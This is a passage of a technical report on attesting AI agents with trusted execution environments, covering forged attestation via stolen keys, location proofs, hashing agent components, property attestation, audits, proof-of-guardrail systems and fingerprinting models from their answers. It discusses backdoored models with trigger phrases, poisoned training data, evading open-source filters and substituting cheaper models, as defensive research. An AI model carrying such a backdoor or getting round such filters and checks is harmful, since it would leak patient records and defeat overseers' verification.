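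It isn't clear whether newer chips have the same gap in their fuse protection. To exploit such a gap, attackers would first need a way to run code on the secure processor. AMD's bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (11 August 2026), which credits Shen, describes a flaw that allows this on EPYC series from Milan to Turin (Zen 5). The attack requires physical access, which AMD considers outside its threat model, but the company released fixes. The bulletin doesn't connect the flaw to BadFuse.

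### When physical access is out of scope

Intel and AMD don't promise to stop someone who tampers with a running server. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change how existing chips encrypt memory.

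The makers do cover some physical attacks. *Proof of Cloud* explains that memory encryption protects against a thief who removes the memory modules and analyses them later. The makers exclude active tampering while the machine runs, such as with an interposer. Whether that exclusion is reasonable depends on who has physical access to the machine.

At a large cloud provider, the assumption is fairly sound. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and comparable facilities at Amazon and Microsoft. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live server and get the data out, probably with several people knowing. But an insider could defeat the protection in 15 minutes, and customers have to trust the provider to prevent that. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as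 separating who runs a chip from who secures it and from who controls the data. Relying on the provider to prevent physical attacks undoes part of that separation.

Governments can also compel a provider to cooperate. The post cites US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient from telling the customer. Its author speculates that chip makers keep their chips' root keys and could be forced to hand them over too. Sakurai also says the maker knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. Anyone who obtained those secrets from the maker could forge reports without access to a server.

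When a customer owns the machine, the harm from the exclusion depends on who the customer is. If the hospital runs the scheduling agent in its own server room, the exclusion does little harm, because the hospital guards the machine for its own benefit. If the scheduling company owns the server, the exclusion leaves out the adversary the hospital is worried about. The company has the machine, the time and a motive to lie about the model, and it can now buy the equipment for less than the price of a laptop.

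The risk is greatest when hosts are anonymous. Some blockchain networks are permissionless, meaning any machine with an acceptable quote may join, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues point out that these networks use TEEs so that they don't have to trust operators, while TEE makers rely on operators for physical security. Nobody is responsible for keeping a machine's owner away from its memory slots, and the owner may have a lot to gain from tampering.

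A gate can face anonymous hosts even if all its honest applicants use a reputable cloud, because an ordinary quote doesn't show where the machine is. A forger with a server on a workbench can claim to be in the same data centre as the honest applicants. The Ritual employee's post gives an example from Google Cloud as of mid-2026. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone can run it on their own TDX server and get a quote that looks just like one from Google.

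### Revoking a stolen key

If the maker learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and every verifier that checks the revocation list will reject the forger's quotes. But thefts are hard to detect. Researchers announce theirs, but a scheduling company that wants to keep its cheap model won't, and its forged quotes pass every check. A verifier might notice quotes from one chip covering more agents than a single server could run, but a careful forger would stay below that number.

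Suppose it takes 60 days for anyone to notice that a signing key was stolen and another 14 for the maker to revoke it, and the hospital downloads the revocation list once a week. The forger can then use the key for up to 60 + 14 + 7 = 81 days. Daily downloads would only reduce that to 75 days.

Revocation may also shut out machines whose keys were never stolen. Intel could revoke one server's key without much harm, but revoking every key that an interposer could extract would exclude most servers with SGX or TDX. If a Milan chip's root seed has leaked, revoking the certificate for one firmware version achieves little, because the thief can compute the keys for other versions. AMD would have to stop certifying that chip entirely.

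An honest owner can use Intel's factory reset for SGX to give a server a new platform identity. Sakurai suggests doing this when the server arrives, in case someone collected information during delivery that could later help them forge reports. The owner still has to trust Intel's reset and the people who handle the server afterwards.

### Proving where a machine is

If physical attacks are cheap but guards can prevent them, the gate must check who guards the machine. Each Intel processor has a unique identifier that a verifier can check from its quotes. In *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) proposed that cloud providers publish lists of these identifiers so anyone could check whether a quote came from a provider's machine. They acknowledged that the customer still relies on the provider for physical protection.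 The identifier also changes when a provider moves a running virtual machine to another server, and the verifier has to learn of the change.

There are now several ways to make such a claim, and they differ in whose word the verifier has to accept.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | New trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Intel TDX so far | The provider's physical security and the TPM |
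| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | The owner's physical security and record-keeping |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm | The organisation's physical security and signing key |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A group of organisations | Any with a usable chip identifier | The members' inspections and votes |
| AMD's keys for cloud providers | AMD and the provider | AMD SEV-SNP | The provider's physical security |

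The protocol in *Proof of Cloud* assumes that a provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain from attacking its own servers. That is plausible for a large cloud company whose customers include banks, but less so for a small host with one valuable tenant. If the link to the TPM fails, the customer is left with the ordinary TDX guarantees. The method also takes time. Sakurai cites the paper's measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a hardware TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM.

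Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are simpler. The owner signs a certificate containing the machine's identifier, and the verifier checks that identifier against the one in Intel's certificate for the machine. A small hosting company can sign such a certificate as easily as Google can. The Ritual employee wrote in mid-2026 that the tools hadn't shipped yet. By September, according to Sakurai, Intel was supplying the tools alongside its attestation software.

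TEE Anchor applies the same idea to processors from different makers. An organisation runs its own certificate authority and signs the identifier of each server it manages. At the gate, the verifier checks the quote as usual, then checks that the organisation has signed the server's identifier. If a server is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its own certificate without waiting for the chip maker. In the 81-day example, that could remove most of the chip maker's 14 days.

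This still works against a forger with a stolen key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. A key taken from a server on a workbench is tied to that server's identifier, which no cloud provider has signed. On AMD machines, the identifier also appears in the report, where a forger can write any value, so the verifier should compare it with the identifier in AMD's certificate. The verifier can't do this for cloud providers' keys, because AMD's certificates for those keys leave the identifier out.

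Sakurai, who works at Acompany, tested TEE Anchor's speed but not its resistance to attack. The check added about 5 milliseconds on TDX and SGX. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Sakurai also excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, so a dishonest technician at an approved data centre could still steal a key that passes the check.

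The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, keeps a public registry that matches chip identifiers to locations. Its members maintain the registry jointly, so nobody has to rely on one organisation's word. Before adding a machine, they may inspect it in person or fit it with a radio tag that shows tampering, and then they vote. This suits networks whose members don't trust one another, but it is slow and costly, and a majority could approve a machine that should be rejected.

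According to the Ritual employee's post, Microsoft's Azure gives its confidential virtual machines a virtual TPM whose certificates show that the machines run in Azure. Google had no comparable signed statement for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines, though it was reportedly working on one. Even with Azure's signature, an outsider can't confirm exactly what Microsoft's own software layer is doing beneath the customer's system.

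### Closed membership

WireTap recommended that networks require some further permission before an arbitrary machine can become a trusted member. Chuang and colleagues describe a strict version in which users list the individual processors they know to be in secure places and refuse to send secrets to any others. They report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or proofs of location. Flashbots plans to admit any machine that can prove it is in an approved data centre, so new operators could still join, but not with servers in private homes.

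A closed list is easy to check and keeps out strangers with stolen keys, but someone has to manage it. That person can favour some applicants, approve a machine after a careless inspection or forget to remove one that its owner has sold. This is a serious drawback for a network that adopted TEEs to avoid such a gatekeeper.

The hospital loses much less, because it already decides which companies to deal with and has contracts with them. But if it lists servers in the scheduling company's own office, it keeps out strangers while the company can still open the case and forge any report it likes. The list constrains the company only if someone else guards the hardware, such as a cloud provider that gains nothing from a cheaper model or a missing filter. The hospital would then ask for a quote and a signed statement of where the machine is, and trust the chip maker and the cloud provider not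 to help the scheduling company lie.

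## Measuring an AI system: weights, prompts, tools and safeguards

Suppose the hospital now has a genuine quote from a machine in a guarded data centre. The quote covers the firmware, the kernel and the rest of the software image, but the same software could run almost any agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found the same gap in *AI Identity* when they examined the credentials that companies now issue to their agents. Those credentials authenticate the running process but not the model weights or the system prompt inside it.

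Otsuka and colleagues separate a model's identity from an agent's. The model consists of its weights, architecture and training data. The agent is one deployment of that model, with a system prompt, tools and its own credentials. Two companies can deploy the same weights and get agents that behave quite differently, so the hospital needs measurements of both the model and the agent.

### What the gate needs to hash

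| Component | What an unapproved change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Substitute a cheaper model, or one that someone has retrained to ignore safety rules |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers a model works on | Make the model read the same words differently |
| Serving code, which loads and runs the model | Skip the filter, or send some requests to another model |
| System prompt | Drop the rule against opening patient notes |
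| Tools | Let the agent send files outside the hospital |
| Safety filter, with its rules and thresholds | Pass text that the approved filter would block |
| Decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words | Make rare and unwanted outputs common |

The serving code matters most, because it usually hashes everything else. If nobody measures it, it can hash the approved weights and then run different ones, so its own hash has to come from the hardware's measurement of the machine. The host could also let the software check a file on disk and then replace the file before the software loads it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by hashing each file as it enters protected memory, so the software uses exactly what it hashed.

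Decoding settings look harmless. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, the approved agent has a 98 per cent chance of refusing a request and a 2 per cent chance of starting to copy out another patient's record. If the operator raises the temperature from 1 to 2, the second chance becomes

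√0.02 / (√0.98 + √0.02) = 12.5 per cent

The weights, prompt, tools and filter all still match their reference values.

### What the hashes miss

An agent that remembers earlier sessions might keep its notes in a file that changes after every booking. The machine can hash that file, but the hospital has no reference value to compare it with. It also has none for the patient notes that the agent retrieves or the messages that people send it, most of which don't exist yet when the agent asks for access. Checking these hashes therefore doesn't stop prompt injection. The machine could sign a record of all this text as it arrives, which would help someone investigate a leak, but the gate has to decide whether to admit the agent before most of the text arrives.

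Tools are only partly measurable. A hash of the tool list covers each tool's name and description and any code on the agent's own machine. If a booking tool calls a web service, the service's operator can change what the service does without changing the hash.

Attestation leaves the most unverified when the agent doesn't run its own model. Many agents send their text to a model company over the Internet and receive a reply, so the scheduling company has no weights to hash. It can attest the program that makes the call, including the address and model name in the request, and an encrypted connection can show that the call reached the real model company. Only the model company can attest which weights produced the reply, although outsiders can look for signs of substitution in the replies.

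### Certifying a fact about a model

The hospital may also want to know something about the model itself, such as its score on a privacy test. The developer could publish a score beside the hash, but if it won't share the weights, the hospital can't run the test itself and has to trust the developer's score.

Property attestation gets round this by certifying a fact about a model. The developer runs the test inside a TEE, and the TEE signs a statement that links the model, the test and the result. If a program *f* takes inputs *x* and produces an output *y*, the evidence in simplified form is

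Sign(H(*f*), H(*x*), H(*y*))

Here *f* is the testing program, *x* is the model together with the test questions, and *y* is the score. The hospital learns that a model with the hash 5c81 scored 94 per cent on a test with the hash b20f, without seeing the weights or the questions. When the scheduling agent later reports 5c81 as its model's hash, the hospital can apply the score to that agent. The same method can certify which training run produced a model, or what share of the records in a dataset describe women.

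*Laminator* used Intel SGX to apply this to classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. One enclave computes statistics about a dataset, another trains a model, a third tests it for accuracy, fairness or resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and a fourth signs individual predictions. Hashes link the enclaves' statements into a chain. If the training and testing statements both contain the model hash 5c81, a verifier can conclude that the test score belongs to the model from that training run.

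People have to supply some links in the chain. A research institute might certify that a set of test questions suits its purpose, which no calculation can establish. Somebody also has to approve the enclave programs, because anyone can write a program that prints "94 per cent" and have genuine hardware sign the result. Duddu and colleagues give the verifier a list of the facts that each approved program may assert.

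Duddu and colleagues tested small models, with at most 14.7 million parameters, on a CPU. Measurement and attestation added less than 0.4 per cent to the time for training or testing and at most about 2 per cent to the time for dataset statistics, but between 39 and 3,955 per cent to the time for a single prediction. The smallest model answered in under a millisecond, while the quote took 29 milliseconds. They suggest attesting a signing key once and using it for each prediction, which reduces the added time to between 17 and 117 per cent. Their table prints those results as 0.17 and 1.17 per cent, but the timings above them give the larger figures.

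They also warn that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data. An enclave can prove that a developer used a program for differentially private training, but if the program has a bug, the proof is still valid and the patients in the training data may have no protection.

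### From classifiers to language models

Laminator kept the whole job inside one SGX enclave. A large language model needs a GPU, and its training data may not fit in protected memory. *PAL\*M*, which shares three researchers with Laminator, moves the method to an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. A property attestation goes like this:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine containing PAL\*M's software, and the TDX module measures the image.
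2. Someone who wants a fact certified, called the initiator, sends the name of an operation, a challenge and the inputs. The operation might be training, fine-tuning, testing or answering a question. For a large or private model, the initiator can say where to find it instead of sending it.
3. The host, which the design doesn't trust, saves the inputs to disk.
4. The software in the virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory, hashes them and carries out the operation, with the GPU doing the heavy calculation.
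5. The software hashes the outputs.
6. It adds the operation, the challenge and all the hashes to the TDX report, along with the GPU's own attestation. Intel's quoting enclave turns the report into a quote.
7. The initiator gives the quote to anyone who needs it. A verifier checks the signature, the challenge, the software image and the GPU, then compares the hashes of the model and data with reference values from parties it trusts.

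The verifier may read the quote months after it is produced, so it usually can't supply a nonce. *PAL\*M* recommends deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead. For single answers, it suggests that verifiers publish expiring nonces, because a developer could otherwise ask the same question many times and certify only the best reply.

### Hashing data that arrives in any order

Training software typically reads records from disk in random order, a few at a time. The host controls the disk and could alter a record at any moment, so PAL\*M has to hash each record when it uses it. A TPM-style chain of hashes would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

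MSH = *h*(*r*₁) × *h*(*r*₂) × … × *h*(*r*ₙ) mod *q*

where *q* is a large prime and "mod *q*" means the remainder after division by *q*.

Suppose *q* is 101 and three records hash to 7, 12 and 5. Their product is 420 in whatever order the software reads them, and dividing it by *q* leaves a remainder of 16. If the host alters the second record so that it hashes to 13, the product is 455 and the remainder is 51. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime for *q*, so an attacker can't realistically search for a different set of records with the same remainder.

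The host could still return record 3 when asked for record 2, and vice versa. This swap would leave the product unchanged, but the order of the data can affect what a model learns. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with its number, so a record in the wrong place changes the product. The method works only if the software reads every record exactly once. A dataset's publisher is likely to supply an ordinary hash, so PAL\*M can also certify that an ordinary hash and a multiset hash came from the same data.

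### What the measurements cost

The table shows how long several operations take in the same confidential virtual machine with and without PAL\*M's measurements. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects.

| Operation | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
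| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, data in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.6% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Computing statistics on a large text collection, data on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 74% |
| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 questions to Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 12.8% |

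*PAL\*M* claims an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations. It divides the added time by the total time, which gives a lower percentage than dividing by the time without PAL\*M. Even so, its MMLU and session figures for Llama are slightly above 11 per cent. All these figures exclude the slowdown from confidential computing itself, because the comparison machine was already running under TDX.

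Multiset hashing took roughly 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record for every operation. That is negligible in a long training run but accounts for most of the time in a quick pass over millions of records. Hashing the 15-gigabyte model took nearly all of the extra 29 seconds for the single answer. The 50-question session took about the same extra time because it needed that hash only once. At that speed, a 500-gigabyte model would take about 15 minutes to hash. That delay would be acceptable for a scheduling agent that starts once a week, but a problem for a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises.

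The design assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as documented. Its threat model excludes side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing, and physical attacks, including interposers on the memory bus. Someone who had stolen an Intel certification key, as Chuang and colleagues did, could sign a perfect score for a test that never ran. The researchers used Tamarin, a tool like ProVerif, to verify that a mathematical model of their protocol meets their security goals. That model treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single trusted unit, so the check doesn't cover the link between them. The prototype requires the language model to fit in one GPU's memory.

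### Safety tests that neither side has to reveal

An outside auditor also has to keep its safety questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to do well on exactly those questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for a developer who won't share the weights and an auditor who won't share the test.

A fresh trusted execution environment (TEE) creates a pair of keys and attests that the public key is its own. The developer encrypts the model with that key and sends it in, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that the auditor's code and the model can't tamper with the result, and releases a single overall score. It then signs a record of the score and the hashes of the model and test, and publishes the record in a public log.

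When a user later talks to the model, another TEE fetches that record, loads the developer's model and compares the hashes. If they differ, it stops. Otherwise each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. Every session starts in a new virtual machine, so nothing remains from earlier conversations. For the hospital, this would connect the model that someone tested to the one booking its patients.

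The protocol's optional first step, certifying quantisation, is weaker. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. A TEE can certify that a small model came from a large one, and Schnabl and colleagues say the developer can then deploy the large model and offer the small one's audit as a valid approximation. The certificate doesn't show that the two models behave alike. In their trial, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.4 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. They report both 54.6 and 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version, and some of the gap may come from other differences in the set-up. A hospital would do better to insist on an audit of the version it will admit.

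The prototype was slow because it ran on the CPUs of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that can't use a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues say it cost 21.7 times as much, but that figure matches their run on an ordinary CPU. They expected GPUs with a confidential mode to bring the overhead down to perhaps five times. Asad and Grunseid later tested such GPUs and found slowdowns of less than 40 per cent, so speed is no longer much of an argument against audits like this one.

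### Proving that the filter ran

A developer might advertise a safety filter and then leave it out, because filters cost money and annoy customers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that a particular open-source filter was running when an agent wrote a reply, without revealing the agent's prompt or other private components.

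The filter sits inside a wrapper program whose code is public. The TEE measures the wrapper as it starts, and only then does the wrapper load the developer's private agent. The hash therefore covers the filter but not the agent. Inside the TEE, the wrapper runs a local server that is the agent's only route to a language model, so it can intercept what goes into the model, what comes out and any calls to tools. When the agent replies, the TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and

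*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the user's message and *r* is the reply. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code and checks it, the signature and *d*.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and talk to people on messaging services. They ran it on Nitro Enclaves and put a demonstration on Telegram. In the chat version, the document left out the user's message, so it showed that the reply had passed through the filter but not which question the reply answered.

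In tampering tests, verification caught all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 single-byte changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the reply. Each change altered something that the check directly compares, so these results confirm that the software works as written. They don't show how well it would resist an attacker who looks for something the check ignores.

The first two rows below come from a set of toxic and ordinary chat messages, and the other two from a set of factual questions. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki is a program that checks claims by searching the web.

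| Task | Outside the TEE | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking text with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing a reply to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Checking facts with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing a reply to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34 per cent. This matches the average of the first two rows, but the average of all four is 30 per cent. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory and so needs a bigger machine. Over a 30-day month that is about $138 instead of $7.50, a small expense for a company that sells software to hospitals.

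### Why a proven filter doesn't prove safety

Llama Guard 3 flagged 54 per cent of the unsafe messages in the test, and 59 per cent of the messages it flagged as unsafe really were. The F1 score combines the two rates:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A perfect filter would score 1. Out of 100 unsafe messages, this filter would let about 46 through, each with a valid proof that the filter had run. Loki did better on false claims, with an F1 score of 0.76.

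Those are honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could also evade the filter deliberately. The filter has to be open source so that users can recognise its hash, which means the developer can test wording against a private copy until something gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that passes off bad advice while presenting a genuine proof. A flaw in the wrapper could also let the private agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the filter, so they suggest restricting the private part to prompts that can't execute as code. Because of these risks, they say that nobody should advertise the system as a proof of safety.

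Their experiment also did not measure the models themselves, which ran on outside companies' services. The agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the content filter called Llama Guard 3, but the measurement covered only the code that made these calls. If the company hosting Llama Guard had replaced it with something weaker, that code's hash would have stayed the same, and users would have kept receiving valid proofs. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside services.

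They propose that the research community decide which open-source filters deserve trust, through shared tests and deliberate attacks, because most users can't judge a filter from its code. That seems right, but deciding which filters deserve trust is the hard part of the problem, and using a TEE doesn't make it easier.

### What a matching hash is worth

A matching hash shows that an agent is the same as the approved version. If that version leaks records when a patient's name contains an apostrophe, every admitted copy will too.

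The worst case is a backdoor. Suppose someone trained the scheduling agent's model to export the day's records whenever a booking note contains a certain odd phrase. The hospital tests the agent on a thousand ordinary bookings, finds nothing wrong and adds the model's hash to its list. The gate then admits only the backdoored model. A proof of training would help a little, since it would show which data and program produced the model, and an investigator with access to the data might find the phrase. But if the attacker planted the examples in the training data, the proof would still be accurate, and the TEE would have signed it despite the poisoned data.

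The reply to this argument is that if measurement shows the scheduling company is running the same file that was tested, the hospital can apply the earlier test results to the agent requesting admission. Without measurement, the hospital can only hope that the files match. Measurement therefore helps, but how much depends on the test.

Suppose the agent handles *n* test bookings, drawn at random from the kind it will handle in real use, and leaks nothing. If its true leak rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 bookings without a leak, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. At 500 bookings a day, that allows an average of up to 1.5 leaks a day. The matching hash means that the estimate applies to the admitted agent, but it doesn't improve the estimate.

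The calculation assumes that real bookings resemble the test bookings. This is reasonable for ordinary patients but wrong for an attacker, who chooses what to send. A trigger phrase might never appear in a million random bookings, yet someone who knows it can use it every time. Test results therefore predict accidental faults well in familiar conditions, but they are a poor guide to any fault that an adversary can seek out.

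The measured configuration also has to include everything that the testers held fixed. If they tested the agent at temperature 1, with four tools and an empty memory, the result is weak evidence of how the same weights will behave at temperature 2, with a fifth tool and six months of accumulated notes. Memory is hard to hold fixed, because an agent that learns from its work drifts away from the version that passed. The fresh virtual machine in attestable audits solves this by erasing the agent's memory after each session. A hospital could require the same of a scheduling agent, but would then have to give it the booking rules again at the start of each session.

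An agent's answers can vary between runs even when its entire configuration matches. Schnabl and colleagues ran one 4-bit model in three set-ups and got MMLU scores of 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent, and they attributed the spread to random sampling. A gate that required at least 50 per cent would have accepted the model twice and rejected it once. A developer who can choose which run to publish could pick the best one, so a relying party should ask how many runs there were as well as what the best one scored.

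If someone does find the trigger phrase or the fault with apostrophes, the hospital can remove that version's reference value and shut out every agent that truthfully reports running that version, whichever company operates the agent.

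## Identifying a model from its answers

The scheduling agent might not run its own model, and might instead send its text to a model company or to a reseller that passes requests on to one. If neither offers a hardware report, the hospital can only send questions and study the replies. A reseller has a motive to cheat because it can charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one.

### Asking the model what it is

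Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models about their identity 500 times each. The replies contained a family name and a developer but little else. Asking for the number of parameters or the level of quantisation succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and the models often refused or made up a figure. Asking a model about its identity therefore can't distinguish an approved 70-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one in the same family.

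A model can get even its developer's name wrong. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (27 per cent) claimed a developer other than their own. Five of the 11 named OpenAI at least once, and one of Baidu's models named "OpenCore AI".

Krishna and Jain (*STEMMA*, 2026) tried to provoke such errors because they expected models to do well on plain questions. They hid the question in stories, unrelated tasks and pictures, and sent up to three follow-ups when a model avoided answering. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82 per cent. These rates measure how easily a model goes wrong under pressure, not how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

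Training data is the likely cause. The web contains a lot of text in which an assistant introduces itself as a well-known product, and many developers train models on another model's output (distillation). *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) linked one form of the confusion to general training data that mentions popular services. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation but didn't test this. They found that the rate fell from 61 to 11 per cent between two versions of Kimi, and from 74 to 14 per cent between two versions of Qwen. The developers may have trained the newer versions to give the right name, in which case the answer depends on that training as much as on the model's origin.

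An operator can also change how a model identifies itself with one line in the system prompt. Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models usually claimed to be LLaMA, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt. If an approved model gives its own name 99 times in 100, and a substitute with such a prompt gives that name 95 times in 100, the name is only weak evidence that the approved model is running.

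A wrong name isn't conclusive either, because a model that names the wrong developer may still be the genuine one.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A better method is to compare the service's answers with those of a copy the hospital trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as a standard problem in statistics, that of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test has five steps:

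1. The hospital collects answers from a trusted copy, such as the developer's own service or the published weights on its own machine.
2. It sends the same questions, with the same settings, to the service it is checking.
3. It calculates a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. It calculates a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if both sets came from the same model.
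5. It flags the service if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list, for example of letters, numbers or colours. Models don't choose evenly, and each has its own favourites. Suppose one prompt offers three colours and produces these invented counts:

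| | Blue | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Service under test | 18 | 17 | 15 | 50 |
| Expected from the service if the models match | 29.4 | 15.1 | 5.5 | 50 |

The expected counts come from pooling all the answers. Red made up 115 of 1,050, so 50 answers should include about 5.5 reds. The distance is Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

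summed over all three colours for both the trusted copy and the service. Here it is 22.3, and most of that comes from the surplus of red. With three colours, the same model would produce a value this large about once in 70,000 tries, so the p-value is 0.000014.

Each of the five prompts gives a p-value, and some prompts may not distinguish the two models at all. Miao and colleagues convert each p-value to tan[π(½ − *p*)], which is very large when *p* is tiny and zero when *p* is ½. They average the results and convert the average back into a single p-value, so one revealing prompt is enough to make the combined p-value small. Because they count anything below 0.0001 as 0.0001, the colour prompt and four uninformative prompts with *p* = 0.5 would give a combined p-value of 0.0005.

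For longer answers, *Model Equality Testing* uses a distance called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within set P + average similarity within set Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

If P and Q come from the same model, the three averages should nearly cancel. In Cai and colleagues' version, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions where their tokens match. To get a p-value, they shuffled the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled distance was at least as large as the real one. If that happened 12 times, the p-value would be 0.012.

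Miao and colleagues tested their method on 16 recent models from 10 families, with each model posing as every other in turn. The average p-value was below 0.005 for all 240 pairs. An audit took 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. Collecting the reference answers cost at most 96 cents per model, and an auditor can reuse them.

### When a genuine model fails the test

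These results come from services that used the same settings as the reference. Miao and colleagues also tested genuine models with different settings. When they added an instruction, such as to answer directly or in lower case, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 per cent of its audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, passing at least 69 per cent of the time under minor changes such as a neutral system prompt.

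The hospital's agent always has its own system prompt, so a reference taken from the bare model would produce constant false alarms. The hospital would need a trusted copy of the whole agent, including the prompt. The test could then reveal a change to the prompt or the model, but not which of the two had changed.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a signal that survives changes of prompt by asking for numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model guesses differently each time on very obscure ones. On some questions in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models don't share. For example, the approved model might always say that a minor bridge opened in 1887 when it opened in 1891.

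The auditor stores several hundred such answers and measures how often the genuine model disagrees with them when asked again. A service fails if it disagrees with the stored answers more often than the genuine model's own inconsistency can explain. The test flagged all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense, and none of 16 genuine services. A later run on newer models had no false alarms in 28 trials. If all 44 trials of genuine services are independent, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6 per cent.

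Fang and colleagues then compared their test with four others on five models under six set-ups, including a customer-support prompt and a medical one. LLMmap, the best known of the four, sends a fixed set of questions and uses a trained classifier to pick the closest known model.

| Test | False alarms in 30 trials of genuine models | Substitutions caught out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
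| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |

Model Equality Testing caught every substitution only because it rejected nearly everything. Fang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so independent confirmation would be welcome. Even so, a gate using some of these tests would clearly reject many honest agents.

### Substitutions that look like noise

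A quantised copy of the approved model is cheaper to run and gives nearly the same answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98 per cent accuracy in telling unrelated models apart, and around 80 per cent for larger and smaller models of one family.

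Benchmark scores didn't help much either, because Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.8. A provider can also keep its temperature setting secret and blame a low score on that setting.

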